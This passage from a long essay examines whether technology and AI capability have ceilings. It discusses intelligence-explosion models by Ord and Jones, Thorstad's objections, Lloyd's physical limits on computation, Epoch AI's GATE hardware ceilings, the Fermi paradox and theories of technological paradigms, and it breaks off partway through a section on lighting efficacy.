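Chalmers nevertheless finds the thesis plausible, because small differences in design ability seem to have large effects. His example is Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important. He calls diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind, though he thinks it more likely that people or machines will choose not to continue. He accepts that physics limits intelligence, but would be surprised if evolution had stopped just short of the maximum.

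### When growth reaches infinity

The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, examines the mathematics of such loops. A common starting point is the equation

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is some measure of an AI system's capability, dA/dt is its rate of growth, and k is a constant. The exponent r shows how strongly present capability affects further progress. If r is 0, capability grows by the same amount each year. If r is 1, growth is exponential. If r is greater than 1, growth is hyperbolic, and capability reaches infinity at a finite date.

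When A starts at 1, that date is 1/(k(r − 1)). If growth starts at 10% a year, A becomes infinite in year 100 for r = 1.1, year 20 for r = 1.5 and year 10 for r = 2. When r is close to 1, a small change in r therefore moves the date a lot.

Diminishing returns seem at first to keep r below 1. Ord takes up an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

L is the amount of research labour and δ is its productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β is greater than 0, because people find the easy ideas first and later ones take more effort. A appears with an exponent of 1 − β, which is less than 1, so growth is slower than exponential if the number of researchers stays fixed.

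AI changes this if it can do the research. Suppose A measures how efficiently AI systems use computing power, and C is the computing power available. The same hardware can then run twice as many automated researchers when A doubles, so L = CA. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

With C held fixed, this is the original equation with r = 1 + λ − β. Its solution reaches infinity at a finite date whenever λ is greater than β.

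If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, then with a fixed number of human researchers the growth rate falls by 24% each time A doubles, because the remaining ideas are harder to find. With automated researchers, r is 1.2 and the growth rate rises by 15% at each doubling, because the research workforce grows fast enough to outweigh the same increase in difficulty. If β were 0.8, the automated workforce would not grow fast enough to do this, and growth would slow.

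Ord points out that this is an explosion of labour rather than intelligence, since the model describes more researchers, not cleverer ones. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, doubts that numbers alone are enough. In such a model, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than an outstanding researcher. He therefore also requires that the share of research tasks AI systems can do grow quickly enough to keep the tasks only people can do from holding up the rest.

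### Why each round has to get shorter

Faster-than-exponential growth does not always lead to infinity. If f(A) is the speed of growth at capability A, a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times gives the date of infinity:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from the starting level to infinity

There is a singularity in the mathematical sense only if the total time for infinitely many doublings is finite. When f(A) = kA, every doubling takes the same time, so the total is infinite. When f(A) = kA², each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the total is finite. When f(A) = A log A, which lies between these two cases, A outgrows every exponential but never reaches infinity at a finite date. According to Ord, Kurzweil preferred this form in a 2003 exchange because he could not see how people would get "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world".

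These equations also treat feedback as instantaneous. In practice, someone has to design, train and test an AI system before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the time for one such round the generation time. A finite number of rounds, each with a finite gain, produces a finite result. Capability can therefore reach infinity by a given date only if infinitely many rounds happen before then, so the generation time has to shrink towards zero.

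The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985. Suppose AI systems do the research that doubles computing speed, and the first doubling takes two years. The systems then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The times add up to four years, by which point infinitely many doublings have taken place.

The rounds must also shorten quickly enough. If the first round took one year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year and so on, about 12,000 rounds would fit into the first ten years and about 270 million into the first twenty, but the number completed by any date would be finite. Ord proves that a loop of this kind reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if the times of all the rounds add up to a finite total and the gains add up without limit. The gains can get smaller from round to round, but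 if the times don't add up to a finite total, no gain per round, however large, is enough.

This exposes a gap in the argument from proportionality, which addresses the size of the gains but not how long they take. Chalmers fills it with Solomonoff's reasoning about faster hardware. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of research on self-improving AI, similarly notes that larger gains in one generation do not necessarily shorten the next.

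Human population is a useful comparison. The philosopher David Thorstad cites a famous 1960 model in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) in which the number of people became infinite in 2026. World population is now a little over 8 billion. It could never have followed that curve to the end, because children take years to grow up and have children of their own. Growth slowed much earlier, as families became smaller.

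### How high and how fast

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops, such as changing the software around an AI model, take seconds, but they improve only a small part of the system and would probably soon stop producing gains. Better training takes months, and a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades.

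A minimum generation time rules out reaching infinite speed in a finite time, but growth can still be very fast. Suppose Solomonoff's rounds halve in length only until they reach some minimum, while each still doubles the speed. The table gives the years needed for ten doublings (about a thousandfold increase) and for twenty (about a millionfold).

| Shortest possible round | Years to a thousandfold increase | Years to a millionfold increase |
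|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| One week | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| One month | 4.3 | 5.1 |
| Six months | 7.0 | 12.0 |
| Two years (no acceleration) | 20 | 40 |

If the ceiling is a million times the starting point, a minimum of one week delays reaching it by only about three months. Acceleration can achieve little when the ceiling is low. If the ceiling is only eight times the starting point, the loop reaches it after 3.5 years with any minimum up to six months, and after six years with no acceleration.

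Ord expects that growth would level off in the end. If each round raises capability by a constant percentage, he describes the course of events in four phases, which he numbers from zero:

- **Phase 0:** human researchers produce steady exponential growth.
- **Phase 1:** AI does more and more of the research, the rounds get shorter and the growth rate rises.
- **Phase 2:** the rounds reach their minimum length, and growth is exponential again but much faster than before.
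- **Phase 3:** capability approaches a ceiling, growth slows, and the later part of the path turns out to be an S-curve.

He lists several possible ceilings on machine intelligence:

- **Intelligence itself:** even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments and could not predict every chaotic system.
- **Resources:** the solar system has one star out of about 200 billion in the galaxy, and expansion beyond it would be slow.
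- **Hardware:** the best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows.
- **Algorithms:** the best possible neural network may fall far short of the best use of the same computing power.
- **Training data:** some skills depend on information that nobody has recorded or could collect in time.
- **The starting system:** flaws in the AI that begins the process may stop it before any of the other limits.

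Some limits apply only to particular designs, such as silicon chips or neural networks. The limits of reasoning apply to any design for thinking, and the scarcity of matter and energy limits all technology. Ord concludes that an intelligence explosion could stop well below the best possible intelligence, and that different explosions could stop at different levels.

Researchers who take rapid progress seriously also expect a ceiling. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) write in *From AGI to ASI*, a report mainly by Google DeepMind researchers, that growth in finite systems typically slows long before it could become infinite, and so follows an S-curve. They add that nobody knows when automated AI research would slow down. Ord is not sure that anyone working on these models believes capability will actually become infinite. The two sides disagree about how high the ceiling is and how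 fast AI could approach it.

### Do harder ideas stop the loop?

Thorstad argues against a demanding version of the thesis, in which growth keeps accelerating until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He thinks a claim this extraordinary needs much better evidence than its supporters have given, though he does not call such growth physically impossible.

One of Thorstad's main reasons is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s the figure was below one. Between 1971 and 2014, the research effort needed to keep Moore's law going rose eighteenfold. Thorstad argues that replacing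 people with machines would not solve the problem, because the difficulty lies in the remaining ideas, not the researchers.

He is right about that, but Jones's equation already includes the difficulty as β, and automated research can still accelerate if λ is greater than β. The figures for Moore's law even support acceleration. If the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, it rose about three-million-fold, while research effort rose only eighteenfold. Transistors therefore doubled about five times for each doubling of effort, which makes λ about five times β in Jones's equation. The loop would have accelerated strongly if the chips themselves had done the research.

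They did not. People did most of it, each new generation of chips needed new factories, and transistors cannot keep shrinking once they are a few atoms wide. For AI software, Tadepalli estimates a comparable ratio of only about 1.07, with a plausible range from 0.45 to 2.52, so the loop could accelerate or slow down. The drug figures are a better warning than the chip figures, because an industry with returns that poor could not sustain itself by automating its research.

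Thorstad also points to bottlenecks. If engineers can speed up nine tenths of an algorithm's work but not the rest, the whole can become at most ten times faster. This is a serious objection to endless acceleration, but as Ord notes, research that ran ten times faster would make a decade's progress every year, even if it never accelerated again.

Thorstad's criticism of particular arguments for an explosion is stronger. Chalmers supports a claim about many generations of machines with one example, Turing, from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful. The example also concerns skill at designing computers, which many people as intelligent as Turing lacked. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2014 that hyperbolic growth was plausible because computing had doubled regularly under roughly constant research effort. Thorstad replies that the effort was not constant,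 and that a doubling of hardware is not a doubling of intelligence.

### The same progress on two scales

Thorstad's other main objection is that performance grows more slowly than hardware. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. He cites Neil Thompson and colleagues, who surveyed chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration. In each field, computing power rose exponentially, while performance improved at best by a constant amount each year.

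The chess result depends on how strength is measured. Ord points out that a player's Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, the odds of beating a given opponent. A 400-point lead corresponds to odds of ten to one, and an 800-point lead to a hundred to one. A program that gains the same number of points every year therefore improves linearly in rating and exponentially in odds.

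Suppose that each doubling of computing power adds 50 points to a program's rating. After ten doublings, the hardware is about a thousand times more powerful, the rating is 500 points higher, and the odds are about 18 times better. The same progress is linear when measured by rating and exponential when measured by odds. On both scales, however, performance has risen much less than computing power, so part of Thorstad's objection still holds.

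Supporters of the Singularity thesis also can't just pick the scale that suits them. Small errors in a weather forecast grow roughly exponentially, so each extra day of useful forecasting requires the starting measurements to be more accurate by a similar factor. The number of useful days therefore grows roughly as the logarithm of that accuracy. Farmers and sailors need the extra days, so the logarithmic measure makes more sense for their purpose. Chalmers recognised the same difficulty in his own argument, writing that if it works on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on another, perhaps a logarithmic one.

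A change of scale can even turn a ceiling into infinity. A machine that makes a mistake in one task out of a hundred completes about a hundred tasks per mistake. If it makes one mistake in a thousand tasks, the figure is about a thousand, and if it makes none, the figure is infinite. Measured as accuracy, the same improvement is only a rise from 99% to the ceiling of 100%.

Ord applies this to a widely used measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a system completes half the time. Thorstad had challenged his opponents to name a measure of performance that consistently grows exponentially, and METR's measure has doubled every four to seven months. But the measure could become infinite if a system became perfectly reliable at METR's kinds of task, even if it remained poor at other kinds of thinking.

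If a quantity grows without limit by a certain date, so does its logarithm. Choosing to measure by one or the other therefore does not affect whether there is a true singularity, but it can affect whether growth is faster than exponential. Supporters need to show that better performance makes the next improvement easier to find, whatever scale they use to measure performance.

Thorstad's criticism succeeds against the claim that anyone has shown a long explosion to be likely, but it does not show that one is unlikely, since diminishing returns can slow the loop or only weaken its acceleration, depending on their size. A short run of data cannot settle the matter either. Ord gives the example of growth that rises from 10% a month to 20% and then 30%. If the rate kept rising by ten percentage points each month, capability would stay finite at every date, even though the early figures look like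 the start of a path to infinity.

The length of each round is easier to compare because it doesn't depend on how one measures intelligence. Ord suggests requiring the leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training. Shorter rounds would be evidence of acceleration only if each still brought a useful gain. If AI systems completed the rounds faster and faster but each successor was hardly any better at research than the last, the systems would be approaching a ceiling.

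## The view that the ceiling exists but is far away

People can accept that technology has a ceiling and still expect it to advance a long way, perhaps very fast, before reaching it. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) proposed the technological completion conjecture, which holds that if research and development do not effectively stop, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. "Possible" here means consistent with physical law and the materials available. In later work he called the end state technological maturity, which he defined as a level of economic productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible.

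The conjecture is about technology as a whole. It implies that designs for every important purpose will end up close to their technological maximum, which is the same endpoint as in the bounded view. It doesn't specify when or how fast technology will get there.

Bostrom supports the conjecture by arguing that there is usually more than one route to a capability. Even if nobody funds a technology, general advances in instruments and understanding may one day make it so easy to develop that a tiny effort succeeds. The conjecture would be false if some capability were physically possible but too hard to develop however long people tried. It would also be false if people could develop some important technology but never did, even though other research continued. The EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* gives a stronger version, in which people eventually obtain all the capabilities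 that physics allows. This version drops Bostrom's restriction to important and basic capabilities, so a single possible technology that nobody ever built would refute it, even if that technology were useless.

Bostrom notes that obtaining a capability does not mean using it. People obtained supersonic passenger flight with Concorde and then gave it up, so the conjecture can be true even if travellers see no progress.

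### Why a low ceiling seems unlikely to Bostrom

Bostrom doubts that technology will level off just above its current level. Known physics seems to permit radical changes in human life. For example, people who kept the death rate of 20-year-olds would live for about a thousand years on average. If engineers could divide the work into feasible steps, technical difficulty would delay such changes but not prevent them. It would prevent them permanently only if every route, including biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI, ran into a barrier such as the need for systems so complex and so intolerant of error that nobody could build them by trial and error or test their parts separately. People might also choose to stop developing the technology, but every country would have to keep to that decision for tens of thousands of years.

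The argument about feasible steps leaves out cost. Suppose each step costs ten times as much as the one before. The twenty-first step then costs 10²⁰ times as much as the first, and the work ends because nobody can pay for it, even though every step is possible. Willems's example of ever larger particle colliders follows this pattern. General progress can make the later steps cheaper, as Bostrom expects, but only if it lowers costs faster than the steps raise them.

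Technology could rise towards a high ceiling gradually or suddenly. Bostrom outlines both possibilities and points out that expecting a sudden rise is different from expecting one soon. One of his routes to a sudden rise is uploading, which means scanning a human brain in enough detail to run it as software. Copying such a mind might take minutes or hours, so the supply of skilled labour could grow explosively until the copies filled the available computers. The ceiling would then depend on how much computing people could get out of matter and energy.

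### The fastest possible kilogram

The physicist Seth Lloyd worked out an upper limit for this in 2000. Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, considered a computer that weighs one kilogram and fills one litre. Its basic operation is to change a bit, for example from 0 to 1. According to quantum mechanics, a system with average energy E needs at least a time of

t = πħ/2E

to move from one state to another that is fully distinguishable from it. The constant ħ is about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. More energy allows faster changes, and the computer can perform at most 2E/πħ operations a second. The most energy a kilogram can contain is its whole mass converted by Einstein's formula, mc², or about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules. Dividing gives the figure of about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second that Kurzweil's extrapolation ran into.

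Spreading the energy over many processors does not raise the total computing speed, because each processor then works more slowly. The ceiling therefore applies to the purpose of computing with one kilogram of matter, not just to one design.

Lloyd did not expect anyone to build the machine. It would have to turn all its matter into energy, and its memory would be a plasma at about 600 million degrees, which he compares to a thermonuclear explosion. It would also make errors, and removing them produces heat. Even with one error in ten billion operations, it would need a power supply of 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the output of the Sun.

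He also estimated how fast a kilogram of matter could compute while remaining in its ordinary state. It contains about 10²⁵ atomic nuclei. If each stored one bit and changed it 10¹⁵ times a second, the total would be 10⁴⁰ operations a second, about fifty billion times less than the absolute limit. Reading out the memory would also be a practical problem, since even 10²³ bits would take thousands of years at a trillion bits a second.

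### How many doublings remain

Lloyd put an ordinary computer of his day at 10¹⁰ operations a second, so reaching his limit would take log₂(5.4 × 10⁵⁰/10¹⁰), or about 135 doublings in speed. At one doubling every two years, that is about 270 years. Lloyd gives a round figure of 250 years and calls it "highly unlikely" that the trend will last.

The starting point matters little. *Going to digital extremes*, a Science News report on Lloyd's calculation, put the best chips of the time at 10¹³ operations a second, a thousand times his starting figure. Nvidia's H100, a chip for training AI systems, performs about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, according to Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), which describes a model of how AI could affect the economy.

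| Starting speed (operations a second) | Doublings to Lloyd's limit | Years at two years each | Doublings to his figure for ordinary matter | Years at two years each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁰ | 135 | 271 | 100 | 199 |
| 10¹³ | 125 | 251 | 90 | 179 |
| 10¹⁵ | 119 | 237 | 83 | 166 |

Each addition or multiplication the H100 performs takes perhaps a thousand of Lloyd's elementary operations. Counting those operations instead would bring the ceiling closer by only ten doublings, or 20 years.

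A ceiling can thus be astronomically far above present performance and still be only a few centuries away, or less if growth accelerates. *The future of growth* (Vinding, 2017) discusses a forecast by the economist Robin Hanson. Extrapolating from earlier jumps in the growth rate of the world economy, Hanson expected another within about seventy years, after which the economy would double every one to two weeks instead of every fifteen years. If computing speed doubled every two weeks, the 119 doublings would take less than five years. Vinding concludes that after such a jump, growth would reach its limits and fall to almost nothing within a century or two.

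Energy use could not keep growing for long either. Vinding cites the physicist Tom Murphy, who assumed growth of 2.3% a year, which multiplies energy use by ten every century. At that rate, solar panels would have to cover all the Earth's land within 350 years and the oceans as well within 400. After 1,350 years, people would need all the energy the Sun gives off. Nuclear fusion would not help, because the power plants would have to give off more energy than the Sun.

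### A limit for any civilisation

Lloyd's limit applies to one kilogram of matter, and people could exceed it by using more. In *Universal Limits on Computation*, Krauss and Starkman asked how much computing any civilisation could do, even if it spread at the speed of light and lasted forever. They found that the total is finite because the expansion of the universe is accelerating.

The gap between us and very distant galaxies grows too fast for light to cross, so nothing that happens beyond this horizon from now on can ever affect us. Machines sent out to collect energy can go only halfway to the horizon if what they send back is to reach us. The region within their reach has an eighth of the volume inside the horizon, and on average seven eighths of the energy collected there is lost on the journey home. A civilisation could therefore collect at most 1/64 of the energy inside the horizon,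 or about 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules. Correcting for the matter the universe contains today would roughly double this figure.

The horizon also gives off very faint radiation, which sets a minimum temperature T for any computer that does not spend energy on cooling. Krauss and Starkman take the minimum energy for processing one bit to be kT ln 2, where Boltzmann's constant, k, converts temperature into energy. Dividing the uncorrected energy by this amount gives 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits for the entire future.

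"Universal Limits on Computation" concludes that Moore's law cannot continue for more than 600 years in any civilisation. This matches 399 doublings starting from a single bit, with one doubling every 18 months. With one every two years, the limit would be about 800 years. Human computing is already far beyond a single bit, and according to Vinding, Krauss later put humanity's limit at less than 400 years.

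The result depends on cosmology as well as the physics of computers. If the expansion of the universe stopped accelerating, the horizon would no longer cut off distant energy in this way and the calculation would not apply. But a large error in the total would hardly change the date. A limit a million times higher would allow only 20 more doublings, which would take 30 years at one every 18 months.

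### Optimized futures

If technology keeps improving, it may reach the ceiling and stay there for most of its history. In *What might we infer about optimized futures?*, Vinding uses "optimized futures" to mean futures in which technologies in key areas, such as computing, data storage, travel and materials, are as good as people or their successors can practically make them. He thinks such a future is perhaps more than 10% likely. Anyone with goals has a reason to want more efficient tools, and technology has advanced for centuries without an overall plan. Undiscovered physics might raise the ceiling, but he expects people to exhaust those possibilities too.

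Vinding also suggests that humanity may be close to the end state in some technologies. He counts computing as close because it could reach its limit within about 250 years at current rates of growth. The electric motors he cites elsewhere are a better example of a technology near its end state today.

Vinding expects advanced civilisations to arrive at very similar technology because they all face the same physical laws. This extends the bounded view's prediction that rival makers will settle on similar designs. His prediction is most plausible for purposes that almost everyone shares, such as storing information. Civilisations that wanted different things might develop different technology, and Vinding allows that even those with the same purposes might choose different trade-offs.

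With fixed hardware, a civilisation could still expand into space, gather information, write different software or change its values. Vinding concludes that improving values and institutions may matter more in the long run than speeding up technology, since many different societies would reach the same technological optimum anyway. That conclusion depends on those societies surviving and funding research until they reach the optimum.

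### What a bearable cost allows

Physical limits such as Lloyd's are too high to make much difference to forecasts for the next few decades. Epoch AI put much lower ceilings into GATE. In the model, hardware efficiency, H, is the number of calculations a year that a dollar's worth of hardware provides. Without a ceiling it would grow at a rate g, which depends on research spending and on how hard the remaining improvements are to find. Epoch AI multiplies g by the share of the distance still to go, measured in orders of magnitude:

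growth rate of H = g × (log Hₘₐₓ − log H)/(log Hₘₐₓ − log H₀)

H₀ is the starting value, 10¹⁸ by default, and Hₘₐₓ is the ceiling, 10²³ by default. Efficiency can therefore rise by five orders of magnitude. After the first tenfold improvement, four of the five remain, so efficiency grows at four fifths of g. The table shows the effect if g stays at the model's initial value of 27.5% a year, compounded continuously.

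| Improvement in hardware | Growth rate at that point | Years to get there with the ceiling | Years without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 22% | 9 | 8 |
| 100 times | 16.5% | 21 | 17 |
| 1,000 times | 11% | 38 | 25 |
| 10,000 times | 5.5% | 67 | 33 |
| 100,000 times | 0% | never quite | 42 |

In the full model g changes with research spending, so these years are not Epoch AI's forecast, but they show how early the ceiling starts to slow progress. At 1% of the ceiling, hardware in this formula improves at only 40% of its original rate, while a logistic curve would still grow at 99% of its original rate. Epoch AI assumes this shape rather than estimating it from the history of chips, so a gradual slowdown in the model's results is not evidence that one will happen.

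The ceiling of 10²³ depends partly on the price of electricity. Epoch AI takes an estimate that chips of the present type could perform at most about 5 × 10¹⁵ calculations per joule, and assumes that hardware lasts ten years and that electricity falls from ten cents to one cent per kilowatt-hour. If electricity stayed at ten cents, the same method would give a ceiling ten times lower. Users of the model can set the ceiling anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵.

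The ceiling on software is even less certain. GATE applies the same formula to software efficiency, which measures how much one calculation achieves compared with 2025. The default maximum is 10,000 in the paper's table of settings but 100,000 in its explanation, and the suggested range is 50 to 100,000,000. Epoch AI calls the figure highly speculative. In one argument, it compares the computing used to train AI systems with the computing a human brain does in thirty years. In another, it assumes that recent progress will continue for about as long again.

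The model also implies a limit on the total amount of computing on Earth, because chips give off heat. If the best possible chips of the present type used energy equal to 1% of what the Earth radiates each year, they could perform about 2 × 10³⁸ calculations a year, or 6 × 10³⁰ a second. That is less than a billionth of the speed of Lloyd's kilogram of ordinary matter.

Most of this gap exists because GATE's limit applies to a particular kind of design. Today's chips constantly erase information, and erasing a bit always releases some heat. Lloyd explains that a computer could in principle avoid erasing anything and so give off almost no heat, though he expects every real computer to give off some. The highest speed people could reach at a cost they would accept probably lies between the two figures, but nobody knows where.

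Even GATE's heat limit leaves a lot of room for growth. The paper cites a 2023 estimate that all the world's AI hardware could perform at most 3 × 10²⁹ calculations a year. The limit is about 700 million times higher, or about 29 doublings away.

### Does the silence of the sky point to a low ceiling?

If technology can go much further, older civilisations elsewhere might already have taken it there. A civilisation could spread across the Milky Way quickly by astronomical standards, yet astronomers have found no confirmed sign of one, a puzzle known as the Fermi paradox. In *A Less Terrifying Universe?*, Corbet (2025) proposes that technology has a fairly low ceiling everywhere. Under this proposal, other civilisations may be well ahead of humanity, but they have made no further leap as large as the use of electricity and do not rely on unknown laws of physics. Corbet calls such technology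 "mundane".

On this view, nobody builds Dyson spheres (structures around a star that capture all its energy) or runs powerful radio beacons for millions of years. Corbet also assumes a modest number of civilisations, roughly 100,000 in the galaxy. Corbet mentions three signs that progress may already be slowing: the slowdown of Moore's law, research suggesting that papers and patents have become less disruptive, and the fall in energy use per person in the United States since 1979. These are weak evidence for a permanent ceiling. They cover a few decades in one civilisation, and people may use less energy because their machines are more efficient or because they have enough.

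Corbet accepts that civilisations with technology near the human level might still be able to send out robotic probes that build copies of themselves, so a low ceiling would not by itself stop them from exploring the galaxy. Corbet therefore adds that civilisations would fear losing control of their probes and would get bored after meeting perhaps a hundred others much like themselves. With probes that spread at a thousandth of the speed of light, meeting that many would take about 1.9 million years, and each civilisation would explore only 0.1% of the galaxy.

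Awkwardly for that model, the Sun would lie within reach of about a hundred civilisations if all 100,000 explored this far. Corbet suggests they might pick up each other's radio signals first and never send probes, and people have hardly searched the Moon or the planets for alien objects. But then boredom, fear and a lack of searching explain the silence at least as much as a technological ceiling does.

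There may also be nobody else in the galaxy. Corbet grants that the silence would be naturally explained if there were very few civilisations and their technology were mundane, but rejects this because it would make humanity exceptional. That is a weak reason, because the members of a lone civilisation would also find that they existed, so our existence does not show that others exist.

The more likely it is that other civilisations exist, the more strongly our failure to see them suggests a low ceiling. Suppose that a low and a high ceiling are equally likely to begin with. Suppose also that, if other civilisations exist, astronomers would have a 90% chance of seeing nothing under a low ceiling and a 10% chance under a high one. If there are no others, astronomers would certainly see nothing. Seeing nothing then raises the probability of a low ceiling from 50% to 89% for someone who is 99%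 sure that others exist, to 63% for someone who thinks it 50% likely, and to 52% for someone who thinks it 10% likely.

The 10% may also be too low. Very advanced civilisations might not want to build anything visible from other stars, and some astronomers argue that searches have covered only a small part of the possibilities. If the figure were 50%, someone who thought it 50% likely that other civilisations exist should raise the probability of a low ceiling only to 56%. The silence is therefore only slight evidence for a low ceiling unless one is already confident that the galaxy is inhabited. A confirmed Dyson sphere, beacon or alien object in the solar system would be much stronger evidence against Corbet's hypothesis, as Corbet acknowledges.

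The silence also has little bearing on technologies that use modest amounts of energy. At GATE's heat limit, the Earth would do hundreds of millions of times as much AI computing as in the 2023 estimate, using about a hundred times as much energy as humanity uses now. That is less than a ten-billionth of the Sun's output, so a search for Dyson spheres would not detect a planet like this around another star.

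## The view that new designs and new purposes keep progress open

Some writers accept that individual designs and purposes may have ceilings, but expect better designs and new purposes to keep technology as a whole advancing. Jason Crawford, founder of the Roots of Progress Institute, argues this in "The Unlimited Horizon", a chapter of his book *The Techno-Humanist Manifesto*. The economists Giovanni Dosi and W. Brian Arthur have explained how one design replaces another.

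### One design after another

Crawford expects AI to advance in this way. In the chapter's first part, *AI can dramatically expand human agency*, he predicts that developers who run out of training text will find more, or build models that learn from less. When models that answered by "intuition" stopped improving, developers built models that reason step by step. When those level off, he expects further gains to come from memory or some other method. Only the change to step-by-step reasoning had happened when he wrote, so the others are forecasts.

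*Technological paradigms and technological trajectories* (Dosi, 1982) offers a theory of why progress comes in such runs. Engineers in a field share a technological paradigm, which consists of a body of knowledge, habits of solving problems and a basic model of the product. A trajectory is the path of improvement they follow within that paradigm. *Technological paradigms, patterns of learning and development* (Cimoli and Dosi, 1995) reports that progress in aviation shows regular patterns in features such as speed, range and take-off weight. Engineers mostly search close to the techniques they already use, so these patterns can persist when prices change, but they break when the underlying knowledge changes radically.

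A plateau may also occur because engineers have made all the improvements their shared knowledge lets them see, even though the best possible performance is still far off. If designs settle at an optimum, the best design should change when fuel or labour becomes more expensive. Cimoli and Dosi, by contrast, expect one or very few techniques to beat the rest whatever the relative prices. A plateau that ended when new knowledge arrived, with prices and laws unchanged, would favour their explanation that engineers had reached the limits of shared knowledge.

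Strange Loop Canon's *Isolated narratives of progress* applies the idea to the economy, describing progress as the sum of many S-curves that rise at different speeds. Progress stays open only if successors keep arriving as often and their gains do not shrink. If each new design ends up ten times as good as the last and a successor arrives every 20 years, performance grows by an average of 12% a year, even though each design levels off. If the wait then doubles to 40 years and again to 80, average growth falls to 6% and then 3%.

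### Technology built from technology

*The structure of invention* (Arthur, 2007) defines a technology as a means to fulfil a human purpose, which is close to the definition in the ceiling hypothesis. Every technology uses some natural effect, and Arthur calls the idea of how to use that effect the technology's principle. Radar, for example, uses the fact that metal objects reflect radio waves, and its principle is to find aircraft by their echoes. Arthur calls a technology an invention only if it serves its purpose by a new principle. In the 1930s people detected distant aircraft by listening for them, so radar was an invention. Watt's steam engine was not, because it only improved Newcomen's by adding a separate condenser. Arthur notes that such improvements can matter more to the economy than inventions do.

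An improvement in this sense brings a design closer to its ceiling, while an invention replaces the design and may have a much higher ceiling. An invention can start from a need that existing methods serve badly, or from a newly discovered effect that suggests a use. Making it work creates further problems. A jet engine, for example, needs one system to stop air surging backwards through the compressor and another to cool the turbine blades. Each system has its own purpose, so a complicated machine gives engineers many new purposes to design for. But these all serve the machine's original purpose, and better cooling cannot take the engine past the limits that apply to every heat engine.

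New technologies also become parts for later ones. *Does Technology Evolve?* (Arthur, 2009) gives the example of the laser printer, which Gary Starkweather made in the early 1970s by having a computer use a laser to draw images on a photocopier's drum. Arthur compares technology as a whole to a chemistry that is still building new molecules. The number of possible combinations grows fast, since ten components can form 1,013 different groups of two or more, and twenty can form more than a million. Most groups are useless, however. If each extra component halved the share of useful groups, the number of useful ones would hardly grow.

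Combination alone is also not enough. Arthur points out that nobody could build a magnetic resonance scanner by combining flint and obsidian. People first had to discover and harness a new effect, the behaviour of atomic nuclei in a magnetic field. His account therefore leaves open whether useful effects will run out.

Arthur and the computer scientist Wolfgang Polak simulated combination with a program that built logic circuits out of simpler ones. Arthur's page on his book *The Nature of Technology* dates the simulation to 2006. In slides about the work, Arthur (2016) reports that a full adder, a basic circuit for adding binary numbers, appeared only after 32,000 steps, and that circuits for adding longer numbers followed quickly. So a long pause in progress need not mean that progress has reached a ceiling. But Arthur and Polak had given the program a list of functions to look for, so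 the simulation shows how designs can arise for existing purposes, not how people come to have new purposes.

### From the candle to the LED

Lighting is a good test because one measure, lumens per watt, covers every design. A lumen is a unit of light weighted by the eye's sensitivity to each colour. A candle burns about 6 grams of wax an hour, which releases roughly 70 watts of heat and gives 12 or 13 lumens, or about 0.2 lumens per watt. The figures for electric lamps come from *Maximum Spectral Luminous Efficacy of White Light* (Murphy, 2013), except for the last row, which is the level a bulb must reach for the European Union's top energy class. The final column compares each source with 370 lumens per watt, Murphy's highest figure for white light of acceptable quality.

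| Light source | Lumens per watt | Share of 370 |
|---|---|---|
| Candle | 0.2 | 0.05% |
| Tungsten filament | 15 | 4% |
| Compact fluorescent lamp, 2013 | 56 | 15% |
| Small LED lamp, 2013 | 57 | 15% |
| LED bulb in the top EU class | 210 | 57% |

The candle's watts are heat from burning wax, while the others are electricity, and power stations lose energy in generating it. If a station turns 40% of its fuel's energy into electricity, the best bulb gives 84 lumens per watt of fuel, still about 400 times as much as the candle.

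The filament has a ceiling because it makes light by being hot. Murphy calculates that an ideal glowing body gives the most light per watt at 6,640 kelvin, slightly hotter than the Sun's surface, and even then gives only 96 lumens per watt. Tungsten melts at about 3,700 kelvin, so a plain filament cannot get close to that temperature. LED bulbs now give more than twice as much light per watt as this ideal body. The limit on glowing bodies does not apply to them because their light comes from electrons that release energy as they move through a semiconductor.

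No new principle can remove the ceiling on the purpose. The definition of the lumen fixes the efficacy of pure green light with a wavelength of 555 nanometres at 683 lumens per watt, and the eye is less sensitive to every other colour. White light has to include some of those other colours. For any mixture,

efficacy = 683 × ∫V(λ)P(λ)dλ / ∫P(λ)dλ

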